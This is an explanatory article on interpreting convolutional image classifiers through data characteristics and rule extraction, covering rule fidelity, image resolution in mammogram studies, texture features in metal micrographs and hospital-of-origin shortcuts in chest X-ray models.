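# Explaining convolutional network decisions through data characteristics and rule extraction

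## What it means to explain a convolutional network by its data or by rules

A convolutional network is a neural network that classifies images by sliding small filters over them in successive layers. Its weights, the constants it uses to multiply and add, are learned from labelled examples rather than set by a programmer. Researchers have applied these networks to images ranging from mammograms to micrographs of steel. The network outputs a score for each class, without an explanation. One way to explain the scores is to find out which measurable properties of the images they depend on, such as resolution or texture. Another is to extract readable if-then rules that reproduce the network's outputs.

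### From pixels to class scores

Stanford CS231n's 2016 course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten categories, in their worked example. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, green and blue value for every pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers for each one.

A filter is a small block of weights. A filter that covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours has 75 weights. The network multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the filter's activation, which measures how strongly it responds to that patch. For example, a toy filter three pixels long with the weights 1, 0 and −1 gives 9 − 9 = 0 over three pixels of equal brightness 9, but 9 − 1 = 8 over pixels that darken from 9 through 5 to 1. It therefore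 detects edges. In a real network, nobody has to design such a filter because training sets the weights.

The network slides every filter over the whole image and produces one map of activations per filter. Twelve filters produce twelve maps, each 32 by 32 because a border of zeros around the image preserves its size. A fixed step then replaces every negative activation with zero. Pooling keeps the largest activation in each 2-by-2 block and discards the other three, which shrinks each map to 16 by 16. The last layer is dense, meaning that each of its units is connected to all 3,072 remaining activations. It has ten units, one per category, and each computes a weighted sum of those activations as the score for its category. The network outputs the category with the highest score.

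Larger networks repeat the filtering and pooling many times. Filters in the first layer tend to respond to edges or blotches of colour. Filters in later layers operate on the maps produced by the layer before them and can respond to honeycomb or wheel-like patterns. VGGNet, the runner-up in the 2014 ImageNet competition, has 138 million weights, about 103 million of them in its first dense layer.

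Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect all of this and write out the exact calculation for any photograph. But that calculation would be nearly useless as an explanation of why the network chose *cat*. Even in the small example, the score for *cat* was the largest of ten sums, each with 3,072 terms. People want a few reasons they can understand, and the network has thousands of weights, most of which mean nothing on their own.

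Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, attribute the missing meaning to superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units, so a single unit responds to several unrelated things. Their review deals mostly with language models, and they regard convolutional networks as the easier case because a filter naturally detects a local visual concept. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, assume one concept per filter in their rule-extraction method but acknowledge that the real relation may be many-to-many. A rule such as "If filter 12 is active, the image is a kitchen" explains a decision only to the extent that filter 12 represents an identifiable concept.

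### Two routes, and a survey that put them together

To explain a network by its data, a researcher alters or compares images along one characteristic, such as sharpness, texture or the hospital that took the X-ray, and records how the network's outputs differ. The explanation describes the images and need not mention the network's filters. To explain a network by rules, the researcher builds a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network, and interprets that model instead.

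*Progress in Interpretability Research of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2019) surveys work from 2016 to 2018 and sorts it into four groups. The first, "data characteristics and rule processing", combines explanation by data with explanation by rules. The other three cover the analysis of a network's internal parts, the explanation of single predictions (for example, with heat maps over the image), and the interpretation of whole models, either by imitating them with simpler ones or by designing them to be readable. Only eight of the survey's 53 references fall under data and rules, while Zhang and colleagues count 21 that take a visual approach.

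The work in that leading group is varied. The group starts with feature selection, which drops irrelevant or redundant input variables to make the model simpler and easier to understand. It then lists a study of mammograms at reduced resolution, a study of metal micrographs, and L2X, which picks out the input features behind a single prediction. Under rules, the survey lists DeepRED, which uses decision trees to turn a deep network into rules, and its forerunner CRED. It also lists ReNN, a network with a rule built in.

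These approaches do not all explain the same thing, and some are not explanations at all. Feature selection happens before training and simplifies the model, but it does not explain the decisions of an existing network. The categories also overlap, since L2X appears again under single predictions, and DeepRED and CRED appear again under whole models. Zhang and colleagues concede that the comparison in the resolution study can confirm that fine detail raises accuracy, but hardly explains how detail influences the decision.

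ReNN is the clearest case of something that belongs elsewhere. Wang (2018), in *ReNN*, set out to find heartbeats in electrocardiograms, which are one-dimensional recordings and not images. The target is the R-peak, the sharp spike that marks each beat. A small convolutional network marks likely spikes from the local shape of the curve, within a window of about 0.64 seconds. A hand-written procedure then works out the average interval between those spikes and scores every moment in the recording by how well it fits the rhythm: a spike roughly a whole number of intervals away counts in its favour. Finally, another convolutional network combines the recording with the rhythm scores. In symbols, for a recording X,

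F = f(X), R = r(F), Ŷ = g(X, R),

where f and g have weights to learn and r is the hand-written rule. Training needs to know how a small change in each weight would alter the output, and it may not be able to work that out through r. Wang therefore trains f on its own, freezes it, and only then trains g.

The rule helps small networks a lot. With eight filters per layer, the plain network missed 64 of about 50,000 test beats and raised 116 false alarms, while ReNN missed 17 and raised 31. With 64 filters per layer, the gap almost disappears. The plain network missed 40 beats and raised 33 false alarms, while ReNN missed 42 and raised 25. A rule about rhythm also suits this data because 97% of the recordings show very little variation in pulse.

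A person can read the middle step of ReNN and see, for instance, that a noisy bump scored low because no beat was due. But the step is readable because Wang wrote it rather than extracting it from the network, and the two learned parts on either side are as opaque as before.

### Extracting rules from a finished network

Rule extraction works in the opposite direction, from a trained network to rules, and long predates today's deep networks. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) sorted the methods of its day by how much of the network's interior each one uses. *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Diederich, 2008) restates this scheme, and researchers still use its terms.

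A decompositional method uses each unit's weights and threshold to find rules for when that unit is active, then joins these local rules into a set that runs from inputs to outputs. Suppose a unit has three on-off inputs *a*, *b* and *c* with weights 3, 2 and 2, and becomes active when the sum exceeds 4. The unit is active if *a* and *b* are on, or if *a* and *c* are on, and these two rules describe it completely. Inputs *b* and *c* are not enough without *a*, because their weights only add up to 4. SUBSET, an early algorithm that Duch's tutorial *Understanding the data* describes, searches for such combinations. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, because *n* inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. A filter with 75 weights would have about 4 × 10²² of them, even if every pixel value were only on or off. Practical versions limit the search, for instance by trying the largest weights first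 and capping the number of conditions.

Pedagogical methods learn rules from a network's inputs and outputs without examining its internals, using the network's answers in place of the true labels. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, did this with TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree (a branching series of tests that ends in a class) by querying the network. A learner with a fixed data set runs short of examples towards the tips of the tree, but TREPAN can get more by querying the network again. According to Duch's tutorial, it considers more than a thousand cases before choosing a test.

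Rules that map inputs directly to outputs are hard to understand when the inputs are pixels. Diederich had a similar problem with text, where the extracted rules were about the frequency of single words out of context and made little sense to readers. The problem is worse for images because a single pixel means even less than a single word.

The 1995 scheme uses the term "eclectic" for methods that combine both approaches. ERIC comes close to this because Townsend and colleagues write rules about individual filters in some layers and treat the rest as a black box.

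An explanation can also be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) criticises two local rule methods, LORE and Anchors, because their rules hold in the neighbourhood of one input and give no insight into the patterns that govern the network's decisions overall. Going from global to local is easier, because a global rule set also explains each prediction by the rule that applied to that image. Work on data characteristics tends to produce looser global findings, which are averages over many images. A ten-point drop in accuracy after blurring, for example, does not show what the blur removed from any particular picture.

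### Accuracy, fidelity and size

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the correct label. Fidelity is the share on which the surrogate gives the same output as the network, right or wrong. A set of rules needs high fidelity to explain the network, because rules that are accurate but often disagree with the network are a separate classifier.

Suppose the network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and the rules classify 80 correctly, with two possible classes. Let *x* be the number of images on which both are right. At least one is right on 90 + 80 − *x* images, so both are wrong on the remaining *x* − 70. With two classes, each image has only one wrong label, so they also agree when both are wrong. They therefore agree on *x* + (*x* − 70) = 2*x* − 70 images. Since the rules are right on only 80 images and the number of shared errors cannot be negative, *x* must be between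 70 and 80. Fidelity, the share of images on which the network and the rules agree, can therefore be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

| Both right | Only the network right | Only the rules right | Both wrong | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 70% |
| 75 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 80% |
| 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90% |

So accuracy does not determine fidelity. All three rule sets in the table are 80% accurate, but the one in the bottom row reproduces all ten of the network's mistakes, while the one in the top row is right on every image the network gets wrong. Anyone who used the top one to find out where the network fails would be misled each time.

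Rules with high fidelity can also explain little. Diederich trained a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, to pick out news articles with a certain emotional tone, and then extracted rules from its answers on 120 articles. The rules disagreed with the machine on only 1.7% of those articles, but on 13.3% (a fidelity of 86.7%) in cross-validation, which tests rules on articles that the rule learner has not seen. Only eight of the 120 articles were positive, and the rules missed practically all of them. A single rule that answered "no" to everything would have matched the machine on 112 of the 120, or 93.3%.

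Even if the rules matched the network on every test image, the two might produce the same answers in different ways. Sawant and Krejčí relay this worry from the researcher Chris Olah about transcoders, which are networks that imitate one layer of a larger network. A transcoder may predict the layer's output using shortcuts of its own and then fail on unfamiliar data, and a set of rules could fail in the same way.

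Rule-set size, as Townsend and colleagues report it, is the total number of conditions in all the rules. Each condition is a literal, either positive ("filter 12 is active") or negated ("filter 12 is not active"). The pair of rules "if filter 12 is active and filter 40 is not, then kitchen" and "if filter 7 is active, then bedroom" has size 3. One of Diederich's rule sets, for recognising the author of an article, has seven rules and 17 conditions, which a reader can understand with some patience. He warns that the large sets that are often extracted from neural networks explain little or nothing.

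Size is a rough measure of how readable a rule set is. Diederich notes that the same content can be written as a few long rules or many short ones, and that the better form depends on what the user wants to know. Size also doesn't show whether anyone knows what a filter named in the rules, such as filter 12, responds to. Smaller rule sets also tend to follow the network less closely. Activations are continuous but literals are true or false, so a method has to use a threshold to convert activations into literals. This step, called binarisation, loses information, and Townsend and colleagues describe the usual result as a trade-off between how well people can understand the extracted model and how closely it follows the network.

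### Questions to put to each case

When researchers blur images to test a network, they remove fine detail but also alter texture, so a drop in accuracy could come from either change. Rule fidelity also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on which images were used to measure it and how many belonged to each class.

A researcher who trains a fresh network at each resolution and compares the results learns how much useful information each resolution holds for training, which is a useful fact about the data. To learn what a given network depends on, the researcher has to keep its weights fixed and change its inputs. Wang's figures come from comparing networks trained with the rule to networks trained without it, so they cannot be used to determine why either kind marks a particular beat.

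An explanation of a network's decisions should be tested in a way that could show it wrong. If the claim is that a network relies on texture, then swapping the texture while keeping the outline ought to change its answers, and unchanged answers would count heavily against the claim. Extracted rules can be tested on images that were not used to extract them, where their fidelity to the network may be no better than if they always answered "no". The names people give to filters are easier to leave untested. If a rule uses "bed" to stand for filter 12, researchers should cover the beds in a set of photographs and check whether the filter's activation drops.

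## Image detail in mammograms and metal micrographs

Some of the signs that radiologists look for in a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, are very small. Microcalcifications, specks of calcium that can accompany an early tumour, typically measure 0.1 to 0.5 mm, according to *MammoDiff*, a 2026 study of mammograms from the King Hussein Cancer Center. If each pixel covers 0.1 mm, a 0.3 mm speck is three pixels wide. If the image is then shrunk to an eighth of its width and height, each pixel covers 0.8 mm and blends the speck into the tissue around it. Researchers still often shrink mammograms to save memory and computing time. *Identifying clinically relevant findings in breast cancer using deep learning* (2025) gives 224 to 512 pixels a side as the usual range.

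### Networks trained at different resolutions

Geras, Wolfson and colleagues (2017), in *High-Resolution Breast Cancer Screening with Multi-View Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much shrinking the images hurts performance, using 201,698 screening exams (886,437 images) from New York University. A standard exam has four views, two of each breast. Their network passes each view through its own stack of convolutional layers, which reduces it to 256 numbers. The network joins the four sets of numbers, feeds them to a dense layer, and then outputs a probability for each of three categories.

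The categories come from BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to report mammograms. BI-RADS 0 means "incomplete" because the radiologist saw something that needs further imaging. BI-RADS 1 is a normal mammogram, and BI-RADS 2 is one with a benign finding. The network therefore learns to predict the radiologist's assessment rather than whether the patient has cancer.

Each view measures 2,600 by 2,000 pixels at full scale. Geras and colleagues shrank both dimensions to a half, a quarter and an eighth, and trained a separate network at each scale. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to chance. They calculated it for each of the three categories, treating that category as positive and the other two as negative.

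| Category against the other two | 1/8 scale | 1/4 scale | 1/2 scale | Full scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete (BI-RADS 0) | 0.587 | 0.585 | 0.611 | 0.618 |
| Normal (BI-RADS 1) | 0.718 | 0.742 | 0.779 | 0.794 |
| Benign finding (BI-RADS 2) | 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.777 | 0.787 |
| Average | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.722 | 0.733 |

The average rose slightly with each increase in image scale. Images at one-eighth scale have a sixty-fourth of the pixels, yet the network trained on them still had about three-quarters of the full-scale network's margin over chance. The amount of training data mattered at least as much as resolution. With full-scale images but only half of the training exams, the average fell to 0.716, slightly below the 0.722 reached with half-scale images and all of the exams.

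The AUC for the "incomplete" category stays near chance throughout, although this category determines whether a patient has to come back. By a standard formula, an AUC near 0.6 has a sampling error of about 0.0085 on a test set with 1,341 incomplete exams and 11,581 others. Sampling error alone could explain the last step, from 0.611 to 0.618, but not the full rise from 0.587. Geras and colleagues also report only one result per scale, which doesn't show how much these numbers would vary between training runs.

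Higher resolution may not improve results on this category. Four radiologists read 500 of the test exams without the patients' earlier mammograms or histories, and their pooled answers reached an AUC of only 0.650 on it, compared with the network's 0.547 on the same exams. The radiologists also agreed poorly with the recorded categories, with a kappa between 0.24 and 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Training on such labels sharply limits how well a network can perform at any resolution.

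Seyyedi, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *SCREENet*, ran a similar experiment at Stanford on 21,264 exams with the same three categories. They used synthetic mammograms, which are flat images computed from a three-dimensional scan of the breast. The average AUC was 0.793 at quarter scale, 0.852 at half scale and 0.906 at full scale. (The paper's prose gives 0.868 and 0.817 for the reduced scales, apparently carried over from its experiment on training-set size.) The loss from full to quarter scale is nearly three times the loss in New York. "Incomplete" was the easiest category at Stanford, with AUCs of 0.813, 0.870 and 0.912, so the earlier near-chance result is not inherent to the category. The two studies differ in hospital, image type and network, and any of these could account for the gap. The Stanford test set had only 100 exams per category.

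Geras and colleagues' networks differed in depth as well as input resolution, with fewer layers for small images. The full set of layers shrinks an image 96-fold in each direction. An input 250 pixels wide, the width at one-eighth scale, would be less than three pixels wide at the last block of layers, too narrow for a 3 by 3 pixel filter. Geras and colleagues skipped the layers that no longer fitted, as did Seyyedi and colleagues when their maps became too small. Even in the layers that remain, a 3 by 3 pixel filter covers a patch of breast eight times as wide at one-eighth scale as at full scale.

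Buyukdemirci and Saritas (2026), in *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection*, trained 18 detectors, most of them with convolutional feature extractors, to draw boxes around masses, which are areas of dense tissue. They trained each detector at six resolutions, from 512 by 416 to 1,600 by 1,280 pixels, without changing its number of weights. They scored the detectors with mAP50, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more masses with fewer false boxes. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

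The median score rose from 0.626 at the lowest resolution to 0.660 at the highest. It rose by 0.074 for the smallest third of the masses (from 0.367 to 0.441), by 0.007 for medium masses and by 0.032 for large ones. We would expect this pattern if the gain comes from detail, since small masses cover the fewest pixels. But Buyukdemirci and Saritas dropped 51 of the 108 combinations of detector and resolution because they scored below 0.60 on the test images. The nine or ten detectors left at each resolution were not necessarily the same ones, so part of the difference between the medians may come from the selection.

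The effect of shrinking images is easy to overstate. In *A Comprehensive Study of Transfer Learning, Resolution Reduction, and Multi-View Classification*, Petrini and Kim (2025) sorted the same collection of digital mammograms into normal and abnormal. They report that halving the resolution cut the best AUC from 0.8510 to 0.8116, and advise against it. However, the network that scored 0.8510 had first trained on close-up patches of lesions, and the one that scored 0.8116 had not. Among networks trained without patches, the best AUC was 0.8134 at the higher resolution and 0.8116 at the lower, which is practically no difference.

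Those results are the best of several runs. Averaged over three training runs, six of Petrini and Kim's seven architectures did worse at half resolution, by 0.008 to 0.037, while the seventh, which had done very poorly at the higher resolution, improved by about 0.11. Halving the resolution therefore probably does hurt performance, but most of the headline drop comes from the patches. On a second collection, of scanned film mammograms, the best AUC without patches fell from 0.8313 to 0.8167, a difference that was not statistically significant.

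Results from other kinds of medical images also suggest that the value of higher resolution depends on the size of the feature being sought. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) studied 816,183 chest X-rays in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*. Increasing resolution from 224 to 512 pixels a side helped most with small lesions and findings that depend on a visible boundary, and hardly at all with large structures. A further increase to 1,024 pixels brought a significant gain in only two of 15 comparisons. For breast ultrasound, *Optimizing breast cancer ultrasound diagnosis* (2025) reports that one network's AUC was slightly lower at 448 pixels (0.909) than at 224 (0.924).

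### Testing a network without retraining it

All these experiments train a new network for each resolution, so they measure how much useful information the images hold. They don't show which details the full-scale network used to classify a particular exam as incomplete, a gap that Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in their survey. For two patients with cancer, Geras and colleagues mapped the pixels that most affected the network's confidence. Such a map shows where those pixels are, but it cannot distinguish a response to fine specks from a response to the blurry outline of a mass in the same spot.

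Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), with Geras as senior author, ran both kinds of test on mammograms from the same university in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*. They blurred the images at eight strengths, the mildest suppressing detail finer than roughly 0.17 mm and the strongest detail finer than roughly 4 mm. They gave the blurred images to networks trained on sharp ones, without changing the weights. They also trained new networks on blurred images and tested those on images with the same blur. The networks had to recognise cancer, and the researchers measured the gap between each network's scores for malignant and non-malignant cases.

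Blur reduced the networks' performance on microcalcifications in both tests. Networks trained on blurred images did slightly better, but they still separated the cases less well than without blur, especially at the strongest blur settings. Retraining could not recover the information that the blur had destroyed.

Soft tissue lesions, which include masses and distortions of the tissue, gave a different result. Networks trained on sharp images did worse on blurred ones, but networks trained on blurred images did about as well as the original networks had done on sharp ones. Blur hardly affected ten radiologists. Fine detail was therefore not needed for the task, yet the outputs of the original networks depended on it. An experiment that only retrains, like the one on BI-RADS categories, would have found almost no effect of detail on these lesions and missed this dependence. Pooling the two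 kinds of lesion would also have hidden it, because radiologists and networks then look about equally sensitive to blur.

The dependence may arise because a network has learned to use some fine pattern as evidence of cancer, or only because blurred images are unlike anything in its training data. Makino and colleagues attribute most of the effect on soft tissue lesions to this mismatch, but they also conclude that the networks use features that radiologists ignore. To locate those features, they asked seven radiologists to mark up to three suspicious regions per image. Blurring everything outside the marked regions worsened the networks' predictions about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring only the inside worsened them less.

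The networks therefore depend on detail away from the lesion. This does not settle which interpretation is right, because blurring outside the lesion usually makes far more of the image unfamiliar than blurring inside it. The sample was also small, since the 720 exams included only 62 breasts with cancer, 26 of them with microcalcifications. However, a second network design led to the same conclusions.

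### Metal micrographs through fixed filters

Ling, Hutchinson and colleagues (2017), in *Building Data-driven Models with Microstructural Images*, applied VGG16 to micrographs, electron-microscope images of metals, without retraining any of its filters. VGG16 is a version of VGGNet that had already learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Texture is one of several cues in everyday photographs, but it is nearly the only one in a micrograph, where the position of a particular grain matters little.

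Ling and colleagues therefore discarded the positions. Let *F*ᵢⱼ be the activation of filter *i* at position *j*, and let *N* be the number of positions. The average for filter *i* is

*m*ᵢ = (*F*ᵢ₁ + *F*ᵢ₂ + … + *F*ᵢ*ₙ*) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

If a filter that detects dots has activations of 0, 8, 0 and 4 at four positions, its average is 3, and the average stays 3 when the dots move elsewhere in the image. A layer with 512 filters turns a micrograph into 512 such averages. Taking each filter's highest activation instead worked poorly on all the data sets. Recording how strongly every pair of filters responds together did no better than averaging, and it needs 512 × 512 = 262,144 numbers.

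Ling and colleagues then gave the averages to a random forest, which combines the answers of 400 decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the training images. They trained the forest on two-thirds of the micrographs and tested it on the remaining third, rotating so that each third served once as the test set, and repeated the procedure ten times. They did this separately for five layers of VGG16, from early to late, and for three data sets.

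| Data set | Images | Classes | What distinguishes the classes | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium alloy | 60 | 4 | Unforged metal, or forging at one of three angles | Middle |
| Steel | 710 | 3 | Main structure: cells, dots or thin parallel plates | Late |
| Powder (synthetic images) | 2,048 | 8 | Mix of particle sizes | Early |

On each data set, the best combinations scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. Using all five layers worked at least as well as using the best single layer, and clearly better on the powder data.

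Ling and colleagues removed VGG16's dense layers, which would have assigned the micrographs to categories of everyday objects, and trained a new forest for each data set and layer. The scores therefore measure how much information about the class the averages from each layer contain, rather than how VGG16 itself would classify the images. Training a new forest each time makes the study more similar to the retraining experiments on mammograms than its fixed filters might suggest.

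To interpret the forests, Ling and colleagues ranked the filters by how much each one helped the trees separate the classes. They then made a picture for each of the top filters by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the filter's average activation, until a texture emerged that the filter responded to strongly. For steel, two of the top three textures were dotted, which matches the dotted structure of spheroidite. The top three filters had average activations of 559, 329 and 33 on the spheroidite images, compared with 72, 55 and 3 on the images with a cell-like structure.

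This is good evidence about what those two filters contribute, because the picture and the measured activations agree. The interpretation is weaker elsewhere. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the relevance of the top textures is less obvious for titanium and powder. One titanium filter has a texture of diagonal strokes, and in a sample micrograph it was most active where the metal had diagonal structures. The researchers did not alter the structures in a micrograph to see whether the forest's prediction changed.

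The paper suggests that the complexity of the textures may explain the differences between layers. Later filters respond to more elaborate patterns, and the cells and plates of steel are more elaborate than the circles and curves of powder. Three data sets cannot establish this explanation, and it compares only steel and powder, leaving out titanium. Chance alone would put two materials in the right order half the time. Nobody measured complexity independently of the result. The data sets also differ in the number of images and classes, and the powder images are computer-generated while the others are real.

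The size of an image's structures, rather than their complexity, could plausibly explain which layer works best. Each layer builds on the maps before it, so filters respond to larger patches in later layers, from 5 by 5 pixels in the earliest of the five to 196 by 196 in the latest. Steel may suit late layers because its structures span more pixels. This is hard to rule out because Ling and colleagues shrank the titanium images from over 2,000 pixels a side to 512 before VGG16 processed them. Running the same micrographs through the network at several magnifications would separate the two explanations. If the best layer changed as the structures grew, their size in pixels would matter, because their complexity would have stayed the same.

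## Hospital of origin in chest X-ray classifiers

Chest X-rays carry traces of the hospital that took them. Technicians place a metal letter on the patient to mark left or right, and hospitals differ in their scanners and in how they process and compress the files. If one hospital has far more cases of a disease than another, these traces predict the disease. A network trained on images from both hospitals can use the traces as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label means. The hospital is then a confounder, because it is related to both the look of the image and the label.

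### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained one convolutional network on NIH images, another on Mount Sinai images and a third on both. They tested all three on images of new patients from NIH and Mount Sinai and on the Indiana images. The table gives the AUCs.

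| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both together | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two networks trained at a single hospital each did significantly worse at the other hospital. The drop in their scores in Indiana was not statistically significant, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the AUCs there are uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction.

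The network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set and 0.815 in Indiana. The lower Indiana score does not show a failure to generalise, because it is the highest Indiana score in the table. Within each hospital, this network did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's data, so its high combined score must come from comparing patients across hospitals.

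Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department on all 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a network trained on images from one hospital could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

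### The AUC of a classifier that uses only the hospital

Suppose hospitals A and B supply 1,000 images each, with pneumonia rates of 30% and 1%.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 300 | 700 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 990 |

A classifier ignores the lungs and gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low one. To find its AUC, pair each of the 310 images with pneumonia with each of the 1,690 without, which makes 523,900 pairs. The image with pneumonia scores higher when it comes from A and the other from B, in 300 × 990 = 297,000 pairs. The two tie when they come from the same hospital, in 300 × 700 + 10 × 990 = 219,900 pairs. In the last 7,000 pairs, the image with pneumonia scores lower. A tie counts as half, so

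AUC = (297,000 + 219,900 / 2) / 523,900 = 406,950 / 523,900 ≈ 0.78.

Within either hospital, the classifier gives every X-ray the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 and a doctor at A or B would learn nothing from it.

Zech and colleagues ranked their test images only by each hospital's pneumonia rate and got an AUC of 0.861. This is higher than in the example mainly because NIH supplied about 80% of the images without pneumonia, compared with hospital B's 59%. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931, only 0.07 higher. Given its AUCs within each hospital, it must have ranked about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals correctly to reach that overall figure.

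### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, few X-rays of infected patients were available, and some data sets took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examines networks trained on such data and calls this situation worst-case confounding. In the example above, the rates would be 100% and 0%, and predicting from the hospital alone would give a perfect AUC of 1. Testing on more images from the same two sources could not reveal the problem.

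DeGrave and colleagues designed a network representative of those in dozens of published studies, then varied it slightly to allow for chance differences in training. They audited hundreds of versions, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*. The networks did well on held-out images from their own data set. On images from other hospital systems, their accuracy fell by half, according to a news article from the researchers' department, the Allen School (2021) at the University of Washington. The article does not give the underlying scores. The researchers then trained networks on the second data set, whose images came from a single region and should have been less confounded. Those networks also did much worse on outside images.

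To find out what the networks relied on, the team used saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the prediction. They also used generative adversarial networks, which can redraw an X-ray from one class to look like the other, revealing what changed. The influential features included text markers, left-right tokens, the corners of the image, the position of the patient and the diaphragm.

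The corners and markers are strong evidence of a shortcut because they contain no lung tissue. The diaphragm is harder to interpret because it borders the lungs, and its position depends on how the patient was lying and how deeply they breathed in. Janizek also warns that a network can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, with problems becoming clear only over many.

### Whether the network used the source

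It is reasonable to suspect a shortcut when a network can detect the source hospital and performs worse elsewhere, but these facts don't prove that a given prediction used one, because patients and disease also differ between hospitals. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. Mount Sinai's pneumonia labels also included cases in which the radiologist had mentioned the disease only as a possibility. A network that used only the lungs might therefore still give higher scores at Mount Sinai and do worse at a hospital with milder cases.

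In the first table, the network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.862 on the combined test set, well above its score at either hospital. It had never trained on an NIH image, so it could not have learned that NIH has less pneumonia. A network can therefore gain at least part of the advantage on combined data without learning this difference between the hospitals.

External scores also depend on how hard the new test set is. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven convolutional architectures on each of four public X-ray collections and tested them on all four. Most scored much lower on collections they were not trained on. One architecture, trained on the Spanish collection PadChest, had an AUC averaged over six labels of 0.944 there and 0.646 on Stanford's CheXpert. But another architecture, trained on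 CheXpert, scored 0.816 there and 0.880 on PadChest. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of collections matters more than the architecture. That is hard to reconcile with their scores for networks trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, which ranged from 0.543 to 0.880. They trained each network only once, though, so some of that range may be due to chance.

A network that relies on a shortcut can also pass an external test. Doctors treat pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with a chest drain, so a network that detects drains will do well at any hospital where most X-rays of the condition show patients already under treatment. It would fail on untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department, and they need the diagnosis most.

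#### Balancing the rates

Zech and colleagues addressed much of this problem with an experiment. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. They trained a new network on each set.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
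| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the networks did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. The AUC at the training hospitals rose when their rates differed, and became significantly higher than in Indiana. This rise occurred whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so the sicker patients at Mount Sinai cannot explain it, though they may explain why the rise was larger when Mount Sinai had the higher rate.

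This is the study's best evidence that networks exploit the source, but it is weaker evidence that doing so harms patients elsewhere. The Indiana scores are lower in the unequal sets, but with so few cases their margins of error overlap with that of the balanced set. The experiment also does not show how the networks recognised the hospital. They could have used the scanner, the metal markers, or the patients, who were on average 16 years older at Mount Sinai than at NIH.

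#### Removing or swapping markers

Chest X-rays can still reveal their hospital of origin after the metal markers are covered. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 images from each of four public collections, cropped them to the lungs and blacked out the top corners, where most markers are. A network still identified the correct collection 99.28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 93.67% on images only 32 pixels wide, and 62.52% after the researchers shuffled all the pixels, which leaves only the mix of brightness levels. Processing can also leave traces in an image's spatial frequencies, which a later section covers.

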